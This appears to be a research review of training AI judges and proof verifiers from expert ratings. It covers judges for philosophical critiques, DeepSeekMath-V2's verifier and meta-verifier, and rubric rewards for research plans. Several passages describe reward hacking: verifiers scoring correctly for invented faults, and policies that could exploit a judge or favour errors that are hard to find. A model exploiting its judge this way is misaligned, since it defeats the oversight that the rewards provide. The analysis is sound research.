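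For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the standard answer and asked it only to extract or compare the final results, rather than judge correctness unaided. They ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, used GPT-3.5 to compare the reasoning among the correct answers, and treated all the incorrect answers as equal. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The cost of all the comparisons among nine answers to a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair.

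With these corrected labels and extra training examples on refusing harmful requests, the policy satisfied the annotators on 65.0% of prompts, five answers more than the baseline and 16 more than the policy with ordinary AI labels at the same stage. The benefit didn't always appear where the labels had improved. Scores on a school mathematics test rose somewhat with the ordinary labels but not with the corrected ones, while coding held up better for a time with the corrected labels, although the coding labels had not changed. The researchers suggest that more reliable labels stabilise the model as a whole instead of improving a particular skill.

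The method requires a standard answer for each problem, so someone competent must already have solved it. Li and colleagues kept using GPT-3.5's unaided comparisons for open questions, summaries and the remaining categories. Test scores also fell with the corrected labels when training ran long enough. They expected that even using GPT-4 as the labeller would only partly solve this problem, because an AI labeller can't check every detail of an answer.

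## A judge trained on expert ratings of philosophical arguments

The Tencent team gave its labeller standard answers for mathematics, but philosophical questions have no such answers. Experts can still rate how good an argument is, and one group of researchers has used such ratings to fine-tune a judge. They tested whether a model trained on an expert's scores can predict the same expert's scores for new arguments.

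### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The ratings come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which covers questions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. These questions have no answers to look up and no agreed method for finding them. The researchers assume that people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on its conclusion. For example, people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory may still agree that an objection about infinite utility is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

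Each item in the dataset consists of a position text and a critique that tries to refute it. The researchers took most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
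- correctness, or how much of the critique is true
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue, or whether the critique keeps to one objection
- overall quality

Raters start the overall score at strength times centrality, then adjust it for insight, errors and writing. A critique that completely refutes a claim carrying half of the position's weight would start at 0.5.

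One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what someone believes, and three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, because calling all of her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too. The same experts gave it between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques are clear and address the central point, so a judge has to follow the logic to tell them apart.

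### The ranking loss

To compare a judge with an expert, the researchers take every pair of critiques of the same position. The loss is zero if the judge ranks the pair in the expert's order, the difference between the expert's two scores if the judge reverses the order, and half that difference if the judge rates the critiques equally. The researchers average these losses over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Reversing a pair that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which is suitably small because such a slight difference may be noise.

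Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A judge that reverses only the last two has an error of 0.1 on one of the three pairs, for an average of 0.03. A judge that reverses only the first two has an error of 0.7 on one pair, for an average of 0.23. Both judges get one pair in three wrong, but the second ranks a poor critique above an excellent one. On the dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model the researchers tried in 2025, had 0.080.

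Like the within-prompt correlation that Ye and Benton used, this measure compares only critiques of the same position. It therefore covers only the 279 of 442 positions that have at least two rated critiques, and few of those have a good spread of strong and weak ones.

### How the judge gives and learns ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the group fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on these ratings. The judge reads the rubric, the position and the critique, and must answer with one digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next word or digit in a step called a forward pass. The researchers take the probabilities of the ten digits, rescale them to sum to one and calculate the expected value, the same weighted average as in direct RLAIF.

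Because nothing is sampled at random, a critique always gets the same rating, and one forward pass takes far less compute than several runs of written reasoning. Training also requires only the expert's numerical rating, which suits a dataset with few written reasons.

In a small preliminary test, the untrained Qwen model had a ranking error of 0.108 with a single forward pass and 0.100 when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 more, reducing its error from 0.065 to 0.050. The researchers could not see Opus's probabilities, so they approximated a single forward pass by turning off extended thinking and averaging eight ratings.

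For training, the researchers turn each expert rating into a bell curve over the digits:

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve. The loss, −Σ q(d) log p(d), is smallest when the judge's probabilities match the curve. For example, if the rating were 6 and the width were one digit, the target would be about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. Training uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of parameters to the model and changes only those.

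If the researchers had trained only the judge's expected value to match a single target, very different sets of probabilities would have counted as equally good. A judge could reach 4.5 by splitting its probability evenly between 4 and 5 or between 0 and 9, although the second split implies that the critique is either worthless or excellent. If they had instead treated one digit as the only correct answer, probability on a neighbouring digit would have been penalised as heavily as probability on the opposite end of the scale, even though expert ratings are too uncertain to justify such a strict target. The bell curve penalises a near miss much less than a large error.

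### Better rankings from a few hundred ratings

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each training set, with three passes through the data. On all five splits, the trained judge ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model did. Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Opus 4.8. The trained judge also often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned before rating and the researchers averaged their results over three runs.

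Three epochs of training was too few. On one split, the researchers trained another judge for twelve epochs and compared the ranking errors on the English critiques with those on their Mandarin translations.

| Judge | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the English error. It used only 262 training critiques, compared with 343 for the shorter run, because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so 262 ratings would take between 22 and 66 hours, a tiny fraction of the time an expert would need to score every output in a training run. After twelve epochs, the judge reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. Its error on new critiques kept falling, although such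 a close fit can mean that a model has memorised its data and will do badly on new examples. The researchers tried the longer training on only one split.

Training helped mainly with bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. The untrained model gave the model-written critiques an average score of 0.72. It scored 17 of them (29%) at 0.9 or above, compared with four (10%) of the human-written ones. The trained judge scored none of the 100 that high.

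The fall to zero may be partly due to a change in how the judge uses the scale. A bell curve centred on 9 loses its upper half because there are no higher digits, so its average is below 9. If the width were 1.5 digits, a judge that matched its targets exactly would give even a perfect critique slightly less than 0.9 after rescaling to 0–1. Training could therefore have made very high scores rarer for good and bad critiques alike. This compression would not explain the better rankings, because it does not change the order of the critiques.

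### Whether the judge learned more than style

The untrained model's high scores for bad model-written critiques also depend on how the researchers selected the critiques. They generated many with language models and had their best AI judges rate them. They kept some that the judges disagreed on and some that the judges rated highly, then made the final selection by hand. The bad critiques that remained were therefore more likely than usual to fool a judge. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, since they did not choose critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. Still, we can't infer from the 29% how often the model would overrate an ordinary bad critique.

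Selection also gave the trained judge a possible shortcut. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge could improve its rankings just by recognising whether a model or a researcher wrote each critique. This shortcut would be of little use in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes all the outputs. A penalty for sounding like a language model would either apply equally to every output and cancel out, or teach the policy to sound less like a language model.

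To test for such shortcuts, the researchers gave the judge rewritten versions of the critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, and its individual ratings hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the judge had simply memorised phrases from the training set. The untrained model's ratings were almost as stable, so its mistakes did not depend on exact wording either.

The results in Mandarin were less clear. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. On the split trained for twelve epochs, the Mandarin error fell nearly as low as the English error, which suggests that the weaker results were partly due to short training.

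Even a translation preserves a critique's length, the order of its points and the type of objection it makes. If weak model-written critiques often complain that a position "oversimplifies" the issue, for example, the judge could learn to mark down that complaint in any wording or language. A stricter test would measure ranking error among model-written critiques alone, because a judge that rewards a policy has to tell good model-written critiques from bad ones.

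### Whose judgement the judge imitates

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Five others rated between 25 and 211 each. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments, and Cooper rated all but 16 of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments must have only one. A judge trained on these data therefore mostly learns to predict one person's opinion.

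The researchers checked how far others shared Cooper's opinion and found that three colleagues came closer to her first ratings than GPT-5, the best model, did. On the critiques that each colleague had rated along with Cooper, the colleagues differed from her by an average of 0.14 to 0.16 and GPT-5 by 0.20 to 0.21, on a measure that combines the gaps on the different dimensions.

In another test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and the ones she had double-checked before the discussion differed by 0.077. A judge trained on single quick ratings therefore learns some errors that the expert would correct on a second look.

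Other disagreements remained after discussion. One position is that a lack of money does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. One critique of this position is that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling they found the comparison. A judge trained on Cooper's ratings learns to treat 0.35 as the correct score, and a policy trained against that judge would learn to avoid arguments that most of her colleagues found good.

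More ratings from Cooper would help the judge predict her ratings better, but would not show whether other philosophers share her standards. Most large disagreements between raters in the test came from different readings of a text and narrowed after discussion. But the raters were collaborators on one project, and the researchers accept that a different group might have disagreed more. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges and sometimes revised them, which may have moved the reference scores slightly closer to the models' scores.

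The researchers give no ranking error for a second expert on the fine-tuned judge's test sets, so it is unclear whether the judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. In the 52-critique test, the experts' first ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024, well below the judge's best result of 0.0532, but the critiques were different and the experts had helped set the final ratings they were measured against. Noise in the human ratings also limits how well any judge can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the dataset's current score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, with an estimated ceiling of about 0.85.

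### From judging arguments to writing them

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a policy against this judge. The researchers call that the natural next step and expect reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Experts would have to rate the new policy's critiques to measure the result. Cooper and colleagues describe an option that takes fewer resources, where a model sees the rubric and several rated arguments against a position before rating a new one. They call these ratings fairly accurate, but the ratings are still a proxy for much the same expert's opinion.

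The closest experiment, from Google DeepMind, is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, then judged every pair in both orders, and its overall preferences became the reward. In a separate test of ranking arguments, a larger Gemma model that took no part in training agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Its Kendall's tau with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.43 to 0.55 between experts.

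Training made the policy more decisive. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, the policy changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Of the stylistic features they measured, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the policy came to use more of them.

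That judge had no training on expert ratings, so a judge fine-tuned on Cooper's scores might reward different features. The benchmarks also tested the policy's moral verdicts rather than how experts would rate its arguments, so a policy could in principle write better arguments while choosing the wrong moral for a fable more often.

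## A proof verifier trained on mathematicians' scores

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier, a judge that decides whether a proof is correct, on scores from mathematicians. DeepSeek then trained a policy to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as the reward. In the last rounds of training, models also labelled the new proofs, with no experts involved.

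Most earlier training in mathematics rewarded correct final answers, which a program can check against known answers. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final answer. Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on final answers were poor verifiers, often accepting proofs with obvious flaws.

### How the verifier learned from expert scores

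The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A general DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them and revised its work over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs from different areas of mathematics:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
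- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The paper does not give the number of proofs they scored, or how often two mathematicians gave the same score.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any faults it finds and ends with a score. Its reward in training was

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

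where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. If the mathematician gave a proof 0, the verifier earned 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and nothing for scoring it 1. An analysis in the wrong format also earned nothing.

### Right scores for invented reasons

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof while listing faults that don't exist. Suppose a proof divides by zero in its last line and a mathematician gives it 0. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the first line still earns the full reward.

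To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses. An analysis got 0 if all the faults it listed were wrong. It got 0.5 if only some were wrong, or if the faults were real but the analysis misstated something or gave a score that did not fit them. Otherwise it got 1. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. In the example above, the imaginary mistake would now reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

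On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from that same model. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier grades higher than a mathematician would. The paper has no expert grades of the analyses from before and after the change.

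The meta-verifier also looks only for invented faults. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. This does little harm while mathematicians supply the scores, because a verifier gets no reward for giving 1 to a proof they scored 0, but it matters more once those scores are gone.

Later work confirms that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to find the errors in 888 proofs written by models, then tested whether other models could find them. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When the researchers also graded its reasons, with partial credit for incomplete analyses, its score fell to 55.1%. The grader was also a model, but unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it could see the experts' annotations.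 It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

### Rewarding the policy

The policy writes a proof followed by its own assessment of it, in the same format as the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues added the second part because a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

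where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m is the grade for the policy's assessment, which the verifier gives after learning the meta-verifier's task as well.

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy receives 0.24 for assessing it as a failure and explaining the faults well, but nothing for assessing it as a success. If the verifier gives a proof 0.5, the policy receives 0.62 in total for an honest assessment and at most 0.50 for giving itself full marks. The policy therefore receives more reward if it finds and repairs faults before it finishes. However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so the policy loses some reward if it reports a fault that the verifier missed.

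Training alternated between verifying proofs and writing them. In each round, the researchers first improved the verifier, then started the policy from the verifier's parameters and trained it to write proofs. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both skills.

### Automatic labels in place of expert labels

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to find them. The researchers first helped the mathematicians by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, then automated the labelling with the following rule.

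1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verification step checks every analysis that reports a fault m times. An analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If the checks confirm no fault in any analysis, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

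The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. Suppose they are 8, 5 and 2, and that five analyses score a proof 1, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0. Each of the three analyses that report faults is checked five times and counts as valid if at least three checks confirm it. If both analyses that scored the proof 0 are valid, the label is 0. If none of the three is valid, the label is 1. If only one of the two analyses that scored the proof 0 is valid, the proof gets no automatic label.

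Using more analyses raises the chance that at least one catches a real error. Suppose each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a proof's one fatal error, and the checks are always right. With eight analyses, the rule labels the proof correctly about 50% of the time, sets it aside 34% of the time and wrongly labels it 1 about 17% of the time. With 32 analyses, it labels the proof correctly about 99% of the time. But if the verifier never detects this kind of error, the rule labels the proof 1 no matter how many analyses it uses, and the next verifier is then trained to score such proofs as correct.

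Shao and colleagues state that automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Their published evidence is one sentence reporting that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't give the rate of agreement, the number of proofs checked or a comparison with how well experts agree with each other. The most useful missing figure is the share of proofs labelled 1 that an expert would call flawed, because the meta-verifier cannot catch these mistakes and they train the verifier to reward bad proofs. Overall agreement could be high even if that share were large, since the rule sets aside many doubtful cases. The researchers also didn't train a comparison policy with expert labels in those rounds, so we don't know whether the automatic labels made the final policy better or worse.

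### Results graded by experts and by the verifier

Mathematicians graded the main results, which include problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a later model from NVIDIA, gives the percentage scores from expert grading on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

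| Test | Problems | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
| CMO 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit for 1 |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic | 30 | Experts | 99.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced | 30 | Experts | 61.9% |
| School-competition problems | 91 | Verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 | 31 | Verifier | Scores rose with more revision |

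The best human score on the same Putnam was 90. These results are strong by the experts' standards, but they came from a large search, not single attempts. For each problem, the policy wrote 64 proofs and the model analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs. They did not grade the policy's work from before training or its attempts without the search after training, so their grades don't show how much of the success came from rewarding the policy with the verifier's scores.

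The expert grades are also the best published evidence about the verifier. Every problem the experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the unsolved problems the policy usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This suggests unanimous approval is a good sign, although the paper doesn't report how many flawed proofs also passed every check.

The results that only the verifier graded are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek's policy was trained to score well with this verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so part of its lead may reflect what this verifier scores highly. On the IMO Shortlist, the policy picked its best proof from 32 attempts, and these proofs scored well above average. But the verifier graded these proofs too, and the policy had learned to predict the verifier's scores, so the result may not show that the policy can recognize better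 proofs.

Changing the grader can change such scores considerably. When the NVIDIA researchers had a model judge regrade DeepSeek's released proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, the average was 73.8%, about 12 points above the experts' figure. Under a stricter rule, the same judge gave an average of 57.7%, about four points below the experts' figure. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-ProofBench, includes an automatic grader but relies on experts for its main results because its authors do not yet consider such graders a perfect substitute.

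### A verifier that rejected too many valid proofs

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier for more advanced mathematics, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. They used about 2,000 annotations by experts with PhD-level training, who had to read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from repairable ones. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth curves enclosing a given area. It mixed up a sign convention in step 5, which is easy to repair. The fatal error came in step 9, which assumed without proof that a shortest curve exists, so an annotator who stopped at the first mistake would have missed it.

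To make good use of the experts' time, the researchers chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts varied. Far more of these difficult proofs were flawed than sound, so the verifier trained on them learned to reject proofs too readily. The table shows how its verdicts on 94 held-out proofs changed as the researchers added each part of their method.

| Stage | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
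|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Additional expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The extra annotations made the verifier stricter and slightly worse overall. If used as a source of reward, it would have denied credit to 43% of valid proofs. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. Two strong models checked the repairs, and about 1,200 repaired proofs became examples of valid work. Models rather than experts had therefore confirmed the labels for more than a third of the final training set.

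The eight-pass rule accepts a proof only if all eight verdicts are favourable. If the verdicts were independent and each accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, the rule would accept only about 19% of valid proofs. It accepted 79.4%, so repeated passes over the same proof must nearly always give the same verdict. If DeepSeek's verifier behaved the same way, this would also limit what its many analyses could achieve.

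The trained verifier outperformed GPT-5.5 on the held-out proofs, though it may have seen other proofs of the same problems in training. It also received a reference solution when one was available. Kong and colleagues used the verifier to grade a benchmark, not to train a policy.

### Labels from models, with human audits

Another way to save expert time is to let models label every proof and have people check a sample. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They grouped these by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the method it used. People then checked a sample from each group in up to three rounds, and the researchers discarded the group if agreement fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

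Twelve of the 30 groups failed, even though every label in them was unanimous. In one group of rewritten proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, people checked 13 proofs marked wrong in all five verdicts and found that only about four were wrong.

The 18 accepted groups averaged 94.3% agreement with the human checkers. Labels for flawed proofs could still be poor, because the checkers saw almost no flawed proofs in some groups. In one such group, they confirmed all 21 labels of "correct" and overturned the only label of "incorrect". The group passed with 95% agreement and supplied 75 "incorrect" labels to the training set. One overturned label is not enough to judge the other 75, so their accuracy remained largely untested.

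The final set had 20,904 labelled proofs, including some from human sources. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand. But the annotators whose work the researchers describe in detail were undergraduates, so their standard may be lower than that of the mathematicians at DeepSeek. When two annotators disagreed, a third person decided.

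The largest verifier agreed with human labels on 82.4% of 238 proofs, up from 72.5% before training. The smallest improved from 71.6% to 76.8%, but its results by type of error imply that it caught only about 57% of the flawed proofs. A policy trained against it would be rewarded for many of the flawed proofs it missed. Yang and colleagues tested whether their verifier could choose the best of several proofs, but did not use it to train a policy.

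A program that could supply the labels would remove the need for human checkers. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check exactly. This produced labels for 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotation. But a Lean step can fail for technical reasons even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model separated the real errors from the technical failures. When another model reviewed 30 supposed errors from each of the two largest mathematical categories, it rated 13 of each 30 as sound. Even so, a small verifier trained on these labels did better on four of five tests than one trained on a large set of human labels for short solutions.

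### Errors that are easier to confirm than to find

Proofs may suit a proxy rater better than most expert work because an error is much easier to confirm than to find. One model-written proof in Yang and colleagues' data relies on a "known inequality" which, for positive numbers whose product is 1, amounts to

a/b + b/c + c/d + d/a ≥ a + b + c + d

The inequality is false, but it looks standard and a busy reader might let it pass. If someone suggests trying 27, 3, 1/3 and 1/27, the reader can disprove it with simple arithmetic, because the left side is about 27.0 and the right side about 30.4. The reader can do this without being able to solve the problem or having noticed that anything was wrong.

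DeepSeek's method depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. The verifier tries many times to find an error, and the meta-verification step checks whether the error is real. Shao and colleagues report that models also need fewer examples to learn to confirm errors, so the method can do more with a limited number of expert grades. This advantage is smaller for philosophical arguments. Cooper's colleagues could point to the exact comparison they disagreed with her about, but hours of discussion did not settle how compelling it was.

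The advantage applies mainly to rejecting proofs. When a verifier accepts a proof, a checker has no specific fault to examine, only the fact that the verifier found none. The policy earns its highest reward for accepted proofs, so training could favour errors that are hard to find as well as proofs without errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open research problems, provides some encouraging evidence. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in each field accepted all 17. With so few cases, up to about 16% of the verifier's acceptances could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. The proofs also came from models that had not trained against this verifier.

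Confirming a fault in a proof does not always settle whether the proof is valid. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Anyone can confirm that a step is missing, but whether the proof needs it depends on the standards of the field. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compared 20 leading models with expert graders and concluded that the models still fall short of expert-level agreement, even on competition problems with an official marking scheme.

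## Research plans and papers graded by rubrics taken from experts' work

Mathematicians can find the errors in a proof by reading it, but the surest test of a research plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive. But published papers record how experts dealt with similar problems. Two teams at Meta have turned experts' published work into rubrics and used the rubrics to reward a policy, without asking experts to score its outputs during training.

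### From a paper to a rubric

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B to plan research, using problems they made from papers.

1. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, reads a paper and picks out up to three new ideas.
2. For each idea, it describes the problem the researchers faced before they had the idea, which becomes the research goal. It also lists 15 features that a good plan must have and summarises the paper's own solution.
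3. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts each list to ten items, checks the goals and items against written criteria, and keeps the best of the three problems.

This process produced 6,872 research goals from machine learning papers accepted at two leading conferences. The experts contributed only the papers, and models chose which parts became grading criteria.

One goal is to design an automatic system that improves the documentation language models read before they use software tools. The table paraphrases the rubric for this goal and gives Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on a plan that Qwen3-30B wrote before training. The plan was to log how models use the tools, look for mismatches with the documentation, and have a model propose corrections.

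| Rubric item | Stated in the goal? | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | Yes | Yes |
| Updates repeatedly from models' use of the tools | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects inconsistencies, gaps and errors | Yes | Yes |
| Scales to many tools at little extra cost | Yes | No |
| Keeps up as the tools change | Yes | Yes |
| Learns by trial and error, as people do | No | No |
| Explores a wide variety of uses | No | No |
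| Stops when successive versions closely match | No | No |
| Handles complex parameters and sources of error | No | No |
| Works with different language models | No | No |

For each item, the judge looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines it breaks. The plan must cover the whole item, be specific, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid unnecessary cost, be ethical and be consistent. An item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty. The plan above did say it would scale to hundreds of tools, but Claude found four violations, including a lack of detail on how to save resources.

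The reward is

R = (items satisfied / items in the rubric) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or is in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. The plan in the table satisfied four of ten items, so by Claude's verdicts it would earn 0.4, or −0.6 if it were too long. GPT-5 found only two items satisfied. It rejected even the first, because the plan claimed to need no human annotation but used a classifier trained on human edits.

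This formula gives every item the same weight. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a more general version that adds up the weights of the satisfied items, divides the sum by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Items with negative weights describe faults. If a rubric lists three desirable features with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer with only the first two features scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the answer also has a fault with weight −2, it scores 3/6, or 0.5.

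### A judge that sees what the policy cannot

During training, the judge was a copy of the starting model whose parameters stayed fixed while the policy changed. The policy received only the goal, while the judge also received the rubric and the summary of the paper's solution, with a note that other solutions could be equally valid.

This makes grading a plan easier than writing one. To satisfy the eighth item in the table, the policy has to identify endless revision as a possible problem and come up with a stopping rule, while the judge only has to check whether the plan contains a sensible one. A model can therefore recognise a better plan than it would have written. Smaller models often grade too leniently, so Goel and colleagues had the judge list the plan's weaknesses before grading any item. This brought its grades closer to Claude's.

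They tested the parts of the method on a smaller policy with 4 billion parameters. The policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. With a judge that used only the general guidelines, it reached 20.9%, so about half of the gain didn't require criteria specific to the paper. With only the rubric, it reached 19.8%. Claude graded all these plans with rubrics of the same kind as those used in training, which could favour the policy trained on both parts, but AI judges that compared the plans without a rubric also tended to prefer the full method.

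Training the policy to imitate the solution summaries reduced its score from 12.0% to 3.4%. The summaries left out important details, and the policy copied their style but failed to meet explicit requirements of the goal. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, imitation did as well as AI feedback when the teacher was strong.

### The experts' verdict on the plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the plans a model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, at 45 minutes per assessment, for a total of 225 hours. They rated the plans before seeing the rubric. After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a model.

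The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% ± 5.3% of assessments. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan on each criterion.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
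| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts thought training improved the plans but made them more complicated. They noted that the trained model tested its ideas more rigorously, while the original model's plans were often vague or ignored constraints.

All three experts agreed on the better plan for only 33 of the 100 goals, favouring the trained model 31 times and the original twice. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, we would expect them to agree on the trained model about 34 times and the original about three times. So although the experts clearly favoured the trained model overall, they may have agreed very little about which particular goals it handled better. Tied scores could also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers compare the judges with the experts and with one another, but they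 give no figure for agreement between experts.

They also had three larger models compare the same pairs of plans.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

A rater that always chose the trained model would match 70% of the individual experts' verdicts, so the kappas are more informative than the percentages. Judged by kappa, GPT-5 predicted the experts' preferences moderately well and Claude barely predicted them at all.

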